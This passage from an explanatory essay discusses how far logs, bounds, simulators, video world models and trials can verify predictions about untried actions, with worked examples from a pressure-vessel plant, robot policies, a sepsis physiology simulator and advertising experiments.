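The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones but were too low. A developer could therefore use the model to choose between two policies, but not to find out how often the chosen one would fail. Small differences between policies would also be hard to verify, because with one real trial per combination, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time would have a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points.

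#### Unfamiliar scenes

For the second comparison, the researchers used an image editor to change the starting scene, then built the edited scene in the real world. They changed the background by adding a coloured cloth, placed a small or large soft toy among the objects, or asked the robot to handle an object that wasn't in the policies' training data.

For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but there were only four kinds of change. If the correlation was calculated over four points, unrelated numbers would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 14% of the time.

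The paper also measures how badly the model gets the order wrong:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[i and j in the wrong order],

where n is the number of conditions, Rᵢ is the real success rate in condition i, and the last factor is 1 if the model puts the two conditions in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0. The model scored 0.06, so it got at least one pair wrong. If it was a single pair among four conditions, their real success rates differed by about 12 points, since (0.12 + 0.12) / 4 = 0.06.

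A further comparison tested five policies under each kind of change. The predictions correlated strongly with the real results, especially for new backgrounds and added toys. Results with new objects were harder to predict because all the policies did badly and so differed little. The videos still helped explain these failures. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, a familiar object from its training.

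The objects in these tests were new to the policies, but the video model had also learned from a huge general collection of videos, which may well have included brushes and teacups. Reaching for an object with a robot arm was a familiar movement in all the tests. So the results support predictions for new scenes much more than predictions for movements unlike any in the robot recordings.

#### Hazards and hallucinations

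The researchers also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. In one, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the generated video showed the gripper touching a person's hand. In another, the video showed the robot closing a laptop with scissors still on it. When they recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

This is a valuable use of an imperfect model, because a predicted accident only has to be plausible enough to justify a careful real test. A safety guarantee, however, requires confidence that accidents won't happen in the scenes where the model predicts none. To get that confidence from trials, researchers would have to test many of those scenes and count the accidents.

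The video model also made mistakes that a physical simulator would not. In one example, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The model was particularly weak at simulating contact with small objects. Generating consistent videos longer than a minute remains a goal.

Such mistakes may do little harm when the model only ranks policies that somebody else has trained. They matter more in planning, which tends to select actions whose results the model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicted that a certain twist of the gripper would make a missing grape appear in the box, the search might well choose that twist.

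*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work and separates eight levels of evidence about a world model, from whether its video looks plausible to whether it helps to produce better policies. Ranking policies in the same order as their real performance is stronger evidence than realistic video, but it doesn't show that a planner can safely optimise against the model. The survey finds that claims about models often go beyond what the tests can support. Few papers test predictions for alternative actions from the same starting point, or measure how far a policy's performance inside the model exceeds its performance outside.

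According to the same survey, older reinforcement learning research had already found that accurate one-step predictions are often a poor guide to how well a model supports control. The survey also warns that many models predict well from real recordings but much worse when they have to continue from their own predictions. The Veo tests at least meet this second concern for eight seconds, because the policies were responding to generated images.

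### Which assumptions held

The predictions worked best when the new action changed something that had already varied in the data. Mexican parents had never seen the subsidy, but the income they lost by sending a child to school already varied between families. Travel times and costs also varied before BART, and predictions based on them were reasonable for people who reached the train by bus or car. For most pairs of genes, the separate effects were enough to predict the combined effect.

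Predictions in all three cases were good on average but had a large error on something specific. The BART model failed where the new option had a feature that none of its variables represented, and its prediction for walking to BART was twelve times too high. The assumption that gene effects are additive fails, by definition, for pairs that interact, and seven complex models couldn't identify those pairs. In the robot tests, the model could predict how a new background would affect success, but it predicted contact between a gripper and a small object poorly.

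We also can't infer from these cases how often predictions about novel actions succeed. People remember the BART forecast because it was so close, and researchers have less reason to publish a model that fails its test. If 20 groups each had a one in ten chance of matching an outcome by luck, we should expect two matches, and we may hear about only those two. Todd and Wolpin note that tests of this kind of model on new data are sparse.

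Urban railways offer a rare sample of forecasts that weren't selected for their success. In 1989, Don Pickrell compared forecasts with results for all ten federally funded American rail projects then in operation. According to Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*, the forecasts exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%. The full BART model's prediction, with walking included, was 82% too high, although it was for shares of commuters in a sample, not total ridership.

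The way officials chose the ten projects may partly explain why they fell short of their forecasts. When the federal government began funding urban railways, it ranked proposals by forecast ridership relative to cost, so a project with an inflated forecast was more likely to be built. Similarly, a planner is more likely to pick an untried procedure if its model underestimates the risk. Local promoters also had an incentive to inflate their forecasts. Nobody chose the Mexican subsidy or the pairs of genes by searching a model for its most favourable prediction, so an agent that plans this way should expect outcomes to fall further short of its predictions than those studies suggest.

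## What the logs can rule out without causal assumptions

Every comparison in the previous section required someone to take the action first. Logs can sometimes show that a prediction is wrong before then, even if nobody knows why the operators acted as they did. For example, even if venting would have ruptured every unvented vessel at the plant, the overall risk of rupture from venting would be only 78%, so a model that predicts 90% must be wrong.

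### Bounds for a single action

Manski (1989), an econometrician, derived limits of this kind in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*. The derivation, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives for yes-or-no outcomes, splits the cases into those where the operators took action a and those where they did something else:

P(y | do(a)) = P(y, a) + (1 − P(a)) · q.

Here P(a) is the share of records with the action, and P(y, a) is the share with both the action and the outcome. The logs give both of these shares but not q, which is how often the outcome would have followed in the other cases if somebody had imposed the action. Because q is a probability, setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible risk.

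At the plant, 264 of the 10,000 vessels (2.64%) ruptured without being vented. The operators vented another 26%, and we don't know how many of those would have ruptured if left alone. The risk of rupture under a policy of never venting is therefore between 2.64%, if none of them would have, and 28.64%, if all of them would have.

| Action imposed | Share of records with it | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk | True risk |
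|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not venting | 74% | 2.6% | 28.6% | 13.6% |
| Venting | 26% | 3.8% | 77.8% | 5.6% |
| Dumping | 0% | 0% | 100% | Unknown |

Each interval has width 1 − P(a), so it is narrow only for an action that the operators took nearly every time. Molinari (2020) proves in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that no narrower bounds can be derived from the data, and stresses that more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow them.

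Molinari also shows that such bounds can never rank two actions, because the interval for the difference in their risks always includes zero. Venting, for example, could lower the plant's risk by as much as 24.9 points or raise it by as much as 75.1. If a safety specification capped the risk at 2%, the logs would still be enough to prove that neither always venting nor never venting meets it. If the cap were 30%, a verifier could approve never venting without knowing anything about the fault. But with the 10% cap from earlier examples, the logs aren't enough to determine, for any of the three actions, whether it meets the cap.

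The same reasoning applies to surveys with missing answers. In an example that Molinari takes from Manski, researchers interview homeless people and try to find out six months later how many have a home, but can't locate everyone. Anywhere from none to all of the people they can't find might have homes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were so often very conservative. The book adds that the bounds on effects are often uninteresting in practice for a similar reason, but powerful when combined with other assumptions.

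### What a correct simulator has to get right

Cornish and colleagues use bounds to check a digital twin rather than to estimate an effect. They look for predictions that no correct twin could make, since logs alone can't show that a twin is correct.

Their definition of interventional correctness requires that, for each starting situation x₀, the distribution of the twin's runs match the distribution of observations that would really follow from x₀ under the same imposed actions.

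A correct twin has to predict how often vessels with the same recorded start would rupture, but not which ones. If x₀ doesn't include the fault, the correct prediction is that 5.6% rupture under venting, even though no individual vessel has that risk. The definition covers the whole course of events, so a twin that predicts the right number of ruptures but the wrong pressures along the way is incorrect. A correct twin also correctly predicts the results of policies that choose each action in response to earlier observations, so an agent could safely plan with one.

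### Bounds for a plan

We could treat a whole plan as a single action and use Manski's formula. The interval's width is then one minus the share of records that followed the plan from start to finish. In an earlier example, the operators matched a twenty-step plan 12% of the time, so the interval would be 88 points wide.

Operators may follow a plan much more often in some circumstances, such as when the pressure stays high after a first vent, so bounds for just those vessels could be narrower. But if the operators skipped the first vent, we don't know whether the pressure would have stayed high after it, so we can't tell whether the vessel belongs to the group.

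Cornish and colleagues avoid this problem by including every record that might belong to the group. They follow each record until it departs from the plan, and keep it if it meets the group's conditions up to that point. They use the actual outcome for records that follow the whole plan, and the lowest or highest possible value for the rest.

Suppose an alarm has sounded at 1,000 vessels, and the plan is to vent each one immediately and again an hour later. The operators vent 900 of them, and the pressure stays high in 300 of those. They vent 270 of the 300 again, and 54 of the 270 rupture. To the 300 we add the 100 vessels that the operators didn't vent at first, because the pressure might have stayed high in any of them after venting. That makes 400 vessels, and the operators didn't follow the plan for 130 of them. The risk of rupture under the plan is 54/400, or 13.5%, if we count all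 130 as safe, and 184/400, or 46%, if we count them all as ruptured.

Suppose the operators had also vented 30 of the 600 vessels whose pressure had fallen a second time. Then 300 of the 1,000 vessels would have followed the whole plan, and Manski's bounds for all 1,000 would be 70 points wide, compared with 32.5 for the other 400 alone.

No method can improve on the new bounds without further assumptions. To prove this, Cornish and colleagues construct a possible world in which every record that departed from the plan would have met the group's conditions and then had the worst outcome. This world produces the same logs, and its risk equals the upper bound. A similar world has a risk equal to the lower bound.

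Each group has to cover a range of readings. We can't get useful bounds for vessels whose pressure is exactly 7.3 bar after the first vent, because practically no vented vessel has that exact pressure, while all the unvented ones might have had it if vented, so the unknown cases far outnumber the known ones. Cornish and colleagues prove this for a setting with no observations before the first action, and conjecture that it holds more generally.

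The bounds are also useful beyond simulators. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) presents them as part of the wider problem of evaluating a new policy from data gathered under an old one, where standard methods assume no hidden confounding.

### How the test works

The testers first use a small part of the logs to choose a plan, an outcome and a group, then leave that part out of the test. If they used the test records to choose, they could pick cases that look wrong only by chance. The outcome also needs a lowest and a highest value. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a rupture, these are 0 and 1. For a measurement such as heart rate, the testers pick two limits and treat any reading beyond a limit as equal to that limit.

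They then start the twin from situations in the logs, using each one at most once, and run it through the plan. The average outcome among the runs that fall in the group is the twin's prediction, and they compare it with the bounds from the logs. Both the prediction and the bounds come from finite samples, so each needs a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one that is valid for any sample size:

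margin = (highest value − lowest value) · √(ln(2/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of records or runs in the group, and α is the accepted chance of rejecting a correct twin. The testers reject the twin only if its prediction lies outside the bounds by more than the two margins together.

This makes the test very conservative. With the plant's 10,000 records, 10,000 simulated runs and an α of 5%, each margin is about 1.4 points. The lower bound for venting is 3.8%, so the test would reject a twin only if it predicted a risk of about 1% or less. The test would pass a twin that predicted 2%, which would also be wrong.

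### A simulator of human physiology

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with records from the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), grouped into 25 combinations.

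They used 583 of the patients to choose what to test and the other 11,094 for the tests. They grouped patients by sex, age and whether a given physiological quantity was above or below its median at each hour. Across 14 quantities, this gave 721 combinations of plan, outcome and group. They tested each combination against a lower and an upper bound, which made 1,442 hypotheses, and generated 26,115 simulated trajectories for the tests. To keep the chance of even one false rejection across all the tests at 5%, they required stronger evidence for each. The first rejection required margins about 1.7 times as wide as for a single test.

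They also repeated the analysis with Manski's bounds, which ignore everything observed after the start.

| Quantity | Rejected with the new bounds | Rejected with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Calcium | 5 of 88 | 0 of 46 |
| Glucose | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
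| Carbon dioxide pressure | 3 of 70 | 0 of 46 |
| Bicarbonate | 2 of 90 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |
| Oxygen pressure | 0 of 78 | 1 of 46 |

The new bounds led to 85 rejections (5.9% of the hypotheses), compared with 22 of 690 (3.2%) for Manski's. The paper's text reports rejections for ten quantities, but its tables show only nine with the new bounds. The tenth may be oxygen pressure, for which only Manski's bounds led to rejections. When the researchers replaced Hoeffding's margins with narrower ones that are only approximately valid, rejections with the new bounds rose to 281.

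Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose, which gives its developers a starting point for correcting the model.

The rejections may be due largely to Pulse's starting values rather than to how it models treatment. Users can set only seven features of a simulated patient at the start, including heart rate and systolic blood pressure, and Pulse gives the rest default values. All but two of the 85 rejections concern quantities that start at a default. So Pulse might model the effects of the drugs quite well but start with the wrong blood chemistry. It would still be incorrect by the definition, but a developer would want to check the starting values before rewriting the drug model.

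The researchers set the limits on the outcomes at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the held-out readings, so the test can't detect errors that affect only more extreme values, which may matter most in a safety case.

### Comparing a simulator directly with the records

A simpler check is to compare the twin's average with the average among patients whose doctors followed the plan. Cornish and colleagues show that this can mislead in both directions. They plot bicarbonate for two combinations of plan and group. In one, the twin is close to the records, but the test rejects it at the first hour. In the other, the gap is larger, but the test never rejects the twin, so it may be accurate. For glucose, two pairs of histograms look almost the same, but the test rejects the twin in only one of them.

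How much the logs can rule out depends on how often people followed the plan. Suppose operators took some action 98% of the time, and 5% of those cases ended in a rupture. The true risk then lies between 4.9% and 6.9%, so enough data would rule out a twin that predicted 8%, only three points above the logged rate. The correct model of the plant puts the risk of venting at 5.6%, nearly nine points below the logged 14.5%, yet no amount of data would rule it out.

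### Wrong models that pass

The plant model without a hidden fault, which recommends never venting, also passes, because its predictions of 3.6% and 14.5% are both inside the bounds.

If we set q in Manski's formula to the logged rate P(y | a), the formula returns P(y | a), so a model that reproduces the logged frequencies always passes. The same is true for plans if the logs include the histories the plan leads to. The test never rules out a simulator built on logged frequencies, because the simulator describes a world without hidden confounding that could have produced those logs. The test is therefore most useful for simulators like Pulse, which draw on knowledge from outside the logs. A world model trained on the same logs can fail only where it fits them badly, and ordinary validation would probably find that anyway.

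Any prediction about dumping passes too, because its bounds run from 0 to 100%.

Cornish and colleagues warn that the method also assumes conditions stay the same between testing and deployment. If the fault rate rose to 0.5 because the crew inspected less often, as in an earlier example, the risk of never venting would be 31%, above the upper bound of 28.6% from the old logs. The test would reject a model that correctly predicted 31%, given enough data, and would pass one that still predicted 13.6%.

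The "no assumptions" bounds still assume that a logged vent has the same result as an imposed one, and that treating one vessel doesn't affect another. If an agent's motor opens the valve much faster than the operators did, the first assumption could fail and the result could exceed the upper bound.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Engineers usually know something about q. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) discusses two modest assumptions that would help here. One is that operators vent the riskier vessels, so that under either action the vented vessels would rupture at least as often as the unvented ones. The other is that opening the valve further never causes a rupture.

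| Assumption | Risk without venting | Risk with venting | Risk with dumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6–28.6% | 3.8–77.8% | 0–100% |
| Operators vent the riskier vessels | 3.6–28.6% | 3.8–14.5% | 0–100% |
| Opening the valve further never causes a rupture | 6.4–28.6% | 3.8–6.4% | 0–6.4% |

The last row bounds the risk of dumping, an action that nobody has taken. If dumping can't cause a rupture, its risk can't exceed the plant's 6.4% risk under its operators, and a verifier with a 10% cap could approve it. But the bound depends on that assumption, and the logs contain no evidence that dumping won't chill and crack the vessel.

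The last row also rules out the model without a fault, because 14.5% is above 6.4%. That rejection is weaker than the ones for Pulse, because it shows only that the model or the assumption is wrong.

Molinari describes another approach, which needs a variable that influences the choice of action but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose two crews take turns on a rota unrelated to faults. The cautious crew vents every faulty vessel and 20% of the sound ones, while the relaxed crew vents 80% of the faulty vessels and none of the sound ones. The risk of never venting is between 1.3% and 37.3% according to the cautious crew's logs, and between 4.0% and 20.0% according to the relaxed crew's. Both intervals must contain the same true value, so it lies between 4.0% and 20.0%. The fault-free model's 3.6% is now just below this range. However, with 5,000 records per crew, the lower bound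 has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so the evidence against the model isn't conclusive.

#### Capping the strength of confounding

Cornish and colleagues also mention sensitivity analysis, which allows for hidden confounding but limits its strength. The methods they list model how much hidden factors influenced the choice of action, but the arithmetic is simpler if we limit the difference in outcomes instead. We assume that if every vessel got the same action, the odds of rupture among vessels whose operators had chosen a different action would be within a factor of Γ of the odds among vessels whose operators had chosen that action. With Γ = 1, there is no confounding and the logged rates are the true effects. As Γ grows, the intervals widen towards Manski's bounds.

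| Largest allowed factor Γ | Risk without venting | Risk with venting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 3.1–4.4% | 9.5–22.5% |
| 5 | 2.8–6.7% | 6.2–37.7% |
| 20 | 2.7–13.7% | 4.4–60.9% |
| No limit | 2.6–28.6% | 3.8–77.8% |

Up to a Γ of about 4.5, the two intervals don't overlap and venting appears harmful. Many readers would overestimate the strength of this evidence, because a hidden factor that multiplies the odds by 4.5 sounds extreme. The factor at the plant is nearly 20 for vessels without venting, because the operators are so good at hearing which ones would rupture. A verifier that assumed a Γ of at most 10 would approve never venting under a 10% cap, although the true risk is 13.6%.

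Too low a cap can also make the test reject a correct simulator. With Γ = 5, the correct model's predictions, 13.6% and 5.6%, both fall outside the intervals, so the test would reject it with enough data.

The logs don't determine Γ. If a similar plant has a fault sensor, its engineers could measure Γ there and use it as a guide, as long as the operators at both plants act on similar information. Otherwise, the owners can report the value of Γ at which their decision would change and ask people who know the operators whether confounding that strong is plausible. Molinari recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds, so readers can see how much a conclusion depends on it.

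## Checking the structural assumptions

A structural assumption that goes beyond the logs can still imply patterns within them. For example, the plant's owners might assume that venting affects rupture only through the pressure. If that is true, certain patterns should appear in the logs, so their absence would show that the assumption is wrong. Such checks are easy to run because nobody has to take a new action. But passing one doesn't show that the assumption is true, since a false assumption can easily imply a pattern that happens to hold.

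### Independences implied by a diagram

A causal diagram that leaves out an arrow often implies that two variables are independent among cases that match on certain others. At the plant, the front-door formula relied on the doubtful assumption that a fault doesn't raise the pressure by itself. We can't test this assumption with logs of venting, pressure and rupture, because the diagram's hidden factor can account for any association between venting and rupture that pressure doesn't explain, so the diagram fits every possible distribution of the three variables.

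The owners could test the assumption by borrowing a fault sensor. The diagram implies that among vented vessels, the pressure falls equally often in faulty and sound ones. Suppose it falls in 80% of 1,800 faulty vessels but in 90% of 800 sound ones. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times, so something in the diagram is wrong, but the check doesn't show what. A fault may raise the pressure, or old age may cause both faults and high pressure, and in either case the front-door formula gives the wrong answer. But high pressure may merely set off the sensor, in which case the formula would still be right, because it doesn't use the sensor.

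The diagram also implies that faulty vessels at the same pressure rupture equally often whether or not anyone vented them. In 10,000 records, about 180 faulty vessels have high pressure after venting, and another 180 have high pressure without it. If about 65% of each group rupture, an ordinary significance test would detect a difference only if the two rates were about 10 percentage points apart. The diagram could therefore pass this test even if venting had a modest effect on rupture through a second route, or effects through two further routes that cancel out. Passing also provides no evidence about dumping, which may have a second route that venting lacks.

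### Instruments and their inequality

The two crews on a rota, whose logs narrowed the bounds earlier, are an example of an instrument. The rota influences whether operators vent, and we assumed that it has no other connection with ruptures. Pearl showed that this assumption implies an inequality. For each action a,

Σᵧ max_z P(y, a | z) ≤ 1,

where z is the crew on duty. For a yes-or-no outcome, the inequality fails exactly when the bounds from one crew's logs lie entirely above those from another's. Both crews' bounds must contain the same true risk, so this can't happen if the instrument is valid.

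The two crews' bounds on the risk of never venting overlap, so the rota passes this check. If 40% of the relaxed crew's vessels had ruptured without venting, that crew's lower bound would have been above the cautious crew's upper bound of 37.3%. We would then know that the rota is related to faults or that the crews affect ruptures in some way other than by venting, but we couldn't tell which.

Many invalid instruments satisfy the inequality. Suppose the relaxed crew also overloads the vessels, so that sound ones rupture 20% of the time instead of 2%. Its bounds become 18.4% to 34.4%, which still overlap with the cautious crew's, so the check passes. The owners would then conclude that never venting ruptures at least 18.4% of vessels, but the true figure at a normal load is 13.6%.

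### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the action can't affect but a suspected confounder can. For venting, engineers could use small leaks in the hour before the operators decided whether to vent. Suppose leaks occur in 30% of faulty vessels and 5% of sound ones, and the logs show that 22% of the vented vessels had leaked, compared with 6% of the others. Venting can't cause an earlier leak, so the operators must have been responding to something associated with leaks.

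This check can catch a failed adjustment. Adjusting for a fault sensor that was right 90% of the time made venting look harmful. If the sensor had captured everything that linked the operators' decisions to leaks, vented and unvented vessels with the same reading would have leaked equally often. But among vessels with a reported fault, 29% of the vented ones had leaked, compared with 10% of the unvented ones. The engineers would know not to trust the adjusted figures, though they couldn't determine the size or even the direction of the error from the leaks alone.

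Passing the negative control test does not rule out confounders unrelated to leaks. For example, the operators might also feel a vibration that precedes ruptures but not leaks. Choosing a good negative control therefore requires some idea of what the confounder is, which engineers often lack.

### Agreement between settings

If a mechanism really is the same at two plants, estimates of it should match. *Transportability without Graphs* turns this into a test of whether a set of variables z is suitable both for adjusting the second plant's logs and for carrying over the first plant's results. If it is, then

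P(y | do(a), z) at the first plant = P(y | a, z) at the second.

The left side comes from an experiment and the right side from ordinary logs. The method assigns each candidate set a prior probability of 50% of being suitable, then updates that probability based on how well the logs predict the experimental results. If no set passes, the method returns no estimate.

For the plants in our example, the fault passes the check. Vented vessels with a fault rupture 20% of the time in both the first plant's experiment and the second plant's logs, and the other three rates match too. The alarm fails the check. When the alarm is sounding, 14.5% of vessels rupture if somebody imposes venting at the first plant, compared with 19.8% of vented vessels in the second plant's logs. We can't tell from this failure whether the logs are confounded, the plants differ, or both.

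Two errors can also cancel. Suppose 90% of the first plant's vessels are faulty and its engineers impose only venting, because leaving a faulty vessel alone is too dangerous. Without adjusting for anything, they get a rupture rate of 18.2%. The rate after venting in the second plant's logs is also 18.2%, because 90% of the vessels its operators chose to vent are faulty. The rates match, but imposing venting at the second plant would rupture only 11% of vessels. The method assumes that such coincidences don't happen across all the actions compared. Testing what happens without venting would have exposed this coincidence, since 54% of unvented vessels would rupture in the experiment, compared with 7.8% in the logs.

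Agreement between logs alone is even weaker evidence. If ten identical plants hired operators with equally good hearing, all ten sets of logs would show ruptures after 14.5% of vents and 3.6% of decisions not to vent. A model that predicted those figures at every plant would look robust, but it could still be wrong about the effect of venting.

### What data can verify

These checks can refute assumptions but not establish them, for a general reason. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) calls a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of tests accepts it with a probability that approaches 1 when it is true and never exceeds a fixed error rate when it is false. An earlier theorem, which the paper builds on, shows that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of distributions in the weak topology. Roughly, a set is open if every distribution in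 it can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

Dependence between two variables is open in this sense, because a correlation of 0.1 stays above zero when the distribution shifts slightly. Independence is not open, because an arbitrarily small shift can destroy it. With enough data, we can therefore verify that a fault and the pressure are dependent among vented vessels, but no amount of data can verify that they are independent. Most missing arrows in a causal diagram are claims of independence.

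The paper's abstract states that assumptions strong enough to justify valid causal inferences are "statistically unverifiable in principle". Its theorems are more specific. It proves that logs never determine every effect of interventions, the result we met with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The main theorem concerns the next step up the hierarchy, from interventions to counterfactuals. It shows that the cases in which interventional distributions determine every counterfactual form a *meager* set, which contains no non-empty open set. It follows that no assumption justifying arbitrary counterfactual inferences from logs and experiments can be verified, even by someone who knows the order in which the variables occur and can sample from every conceivable experiment.

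The paper states no such corollary for the step that matters most to an agent, from logs to the effects of actions, but we can derive one. Suppose a true assumption, together with the logs, determines the effect of venting. Some rival model produces the same logs but a different effect, so the assumption is false in the rival. Any test that uses only the logs is equally likely to accept the assumption under either model, so it can't accept it with probability near 1 under the true model and below 5% under the rival.

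Experiments make it possible to verify open claims about interventions, such as the claim that always venting ruptures fewer than 10% of vessels. The paper's main theorem therefore doesn't apply to a safety specification that caps this risk. It does apply to one that forbids the agent to rupture a vessel that would otherwise have survived, because that is a counterfactual. Even if we knew exactly that 5.6% of vessels rupture with venting and 13.6% without, the share of vessels that rupture with venting but would have survived without it could be anything from zero to 5.6%.

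We may still have good reason to believe an assumption we can't verify. Ibeling and Icard acknowledge that researchers sometimes justify assumptions by background or expert knowledge. Such knowledge usually comes from other settings, in which case we need a reason to think it applies to this one.

### The extrapolator's circle

To apply the first plant's rupture rates to the second, the owners need to know that the two plants' vessels behave alike. They could find out directly by venting vessels at the second plant and counting the ruptures, but then they would no longer need the first plant's results. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). It comes from a debate about animal experiments, in which critics argued that researchers can show that a rat is a good model for people only by learning about people what they had hoped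 to learn from the rat.

Steel replies that we can often establish enough similarity without knowing the effect in the target. Researchers first work out each step of the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the target only at the steps where important differences are likely. They can often skip the early steps too, because a difference there that matters to the outcome should also show up in later steps. Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that readily causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. By comparing how rats, mice and people process the toxin, researchers could judge that rats were the better guide to people without testing the toxin on people.

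For the plant, the chain might run from opening the valve to a fall in pressure, then to stress in the vessel wall, and finally to whether the vessel ruptures. Engineers could measure the stress at the second plant after opening the valve a few times. A narrower vent or a faster motor should affect this measurement, so they wouldn't need to compare the two plants' vents and motors separately. They would still need to know how much stress the second plant's metal can take, but they could test a sample of the metal without rupturing a vessel.

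I think this breaks the circle, but only when we already know a good deal. A comparison at a late step misses any causal route that bypasses that step. If rapid venting chills the metal and makes it brittle, the stress readings could match perfectly while the risk doubled. Somebody has to think of brittleness, and they would do so from experience with other metals in other plants. Steel's method is also better at supporting a conclusion such as "this toxin probably causes cancer in people" than at supporting the precise risk estimate that a verifier needs. The comparison is even harder with a learned world model, because its latent state usually has no steps that an engineer could name and measure.

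### Logs compared with randomised trials

Where a randomised trial exists, we can check directly whether estimates from adjusted logs match its results. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) did this for 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook. The company had randomly withheld adverts from some users, which gave the true effects. The researchers ignored the randomisation and tried to recover those effects by comparing users who saw an advert with users who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 recorded features of each user.

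One method, propensity score matching, compares users who had similar estimated chances of seeing the advert. The other, double machine learning, predicts both exposure and outcome from the features, then looks for a relationship between the errors in the two predictions. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which the adverts increased an outcome.

| Outcome | Randomised trials | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
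|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps towards a purchase | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overestimated the median effect by a factor of about three to five. Conditions were favourable for adjustment, with enormous samples and more features than most advertisers could get. But although Facebook's own software chose which adverts to show, its logs may not have contained everything that determined whether a user saw one. That also depends on when and how much the user is online, and people who are online more may also buy more.

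Outside its own field, such a benchmark is useful mainly as a warning. Within the field, it could help set Γ, the cap on hidden confounding from the previous section, for the next campaign. But this assumes that the next campaign resembles the 663 in the benchmark, so it has the same problem as the extrapolator. Also, a benchmark can include only actions that someone was willing to randomise, so it can't measure how wrong estimates from logs are for other actions.

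### What a trial can settle

Yu proved, with the example of an untried action, that a single trial can settle a question that no amount of logs can. But that example is as favourable to experiments as possible, because there are only two candidate environments, the untried action has opposite outcomes in them, and the outcome of each action is certain. The informative trial is also the untried action itself, so if the action were dumping the contents, testing whether it was safe could blow up the plant.

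When outcomes are random, trying an action once rarely shows which model is right. Three models fit the plant's logs, in which venting helps (the truth), harms, or does nothing. The table shows roughly how many vessels the owners would need in a trial to distinguish the true model from each alternative, with about a 5% chance of error either way.

| Action imposed | Alternative to rule out | Vessels needed | Ruptures expected | Ruptures under the operators |
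|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venting | Venting harms | 130 | 7 | 8 |
| Not venting | Venting harms | 90 | 12 | 6 |
| Venting | Venting does nothing | 9,500 | 532 | 608 |
| Not venting | Venting does nothing | 200 | 27 | 13 |

Leaving vessels unvented needs fewer vessels to show whether venting helps, but it causes about twice as many ruptures as the operators would have had. Imposing venting is safe, but it would need thousands of vessels to show that venting helps at all. The owners can choose a policy without knowing that. After 130 vessels, the safe trial leaves two possible models, which predict risks of 5.6% and 6.4% from always venting. Both are under the 10% cap, and no other policy would do better under either model.

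The owners couldn't have known in advance that the trial was safe, since one of their models predicted 19 ruptures. They could limit the damage by stopping early if ruptures came too fast.

### Certifying that the remaining models agree

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) bases a procedure on the idea that agreement between models is enough. The procedure starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations. It finds the lowest-cost intervention for which two of them predict different results, performs it on the real system, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every intervention within a chosen cost limit. The cost of an intervention depends on which variables it moves away from their observed values, so by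 default the procedure tries small departures first.

The procedure stops when the remaining candidates agree with each other on every intervention within the limit, which anyone can check without knowing which candidate is true. If the true model was among the original candidates, the procedure never discards it, so the remaining candidates also agree with it on those interventions. If the procedure discards every candidate, the true model wasn't among them.

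They also prove lower limits on the resources such a certificate requires. If each intervention has a yes-or-no result, sorting the candidates into C groups that behave differently takes at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case, or ten for a thousand groups. Deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given resource limit can be computationally hard.

In the main experiment, the real systems were neural networks that classified images of three handwritten digits. Ink colour varied with the size of the digit, so a network could classify the images correctly by either shape or colour. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. But when researchers edited a single digit, breaking the link between shape and colour, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image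 to certify what each network was responding to.

Every certificate was correct when the network's true structure was among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, some certificates were wrong, and the procedure did not reveal this. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that 20 further interventions, chosen at random, refuted 69% of the wrong certificates. Random checks work well against a model that is often wrong. If a certificate is wrong about 5% of interventions, 20 checks expose it with probability 64%. If it is wrong about only 1%, the probability falls to 18%, so the checks would probably miss a rare error even if it were disastrous.

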